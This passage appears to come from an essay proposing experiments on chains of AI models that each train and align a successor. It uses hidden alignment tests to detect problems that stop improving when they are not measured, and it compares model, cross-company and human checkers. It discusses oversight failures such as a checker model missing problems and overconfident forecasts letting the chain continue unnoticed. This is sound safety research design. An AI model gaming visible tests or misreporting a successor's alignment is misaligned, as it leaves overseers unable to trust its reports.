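Anthropic's hidden tests covered the same ten problems as the visible ones. A harder version would hide some problems entirely. Developers would have each model in a series train a slightly more capable successor. Each model would get tests for half of a list of alignment problems, while a separate team kept the other half secret and measured those too. If the chain works, both sets of problems should shrink at every step, but if Gao is right, the secret ones will stop shrinking while the others continue to.

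The same series could show whether resembling the successor helps a checker. Three checkers would look for the secret problems: the model that did the training, an equally capable model from another company, and a team of people with the same tools and time to revise their ideas. If the model that did the training found the most, its familiarity with the successor would have helped more than an outsider's independence. If it kept missing problems that the other two found, developers should not give it the final decision.

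Each model should also forecast how its successor will do on the secret problems before anyone reveals the results. A model whose forecasts stayed accurate could stop the chain at a successor it couldn't align. If the forecasts became overconfident, the chain would continue past that point without anyone noticing.
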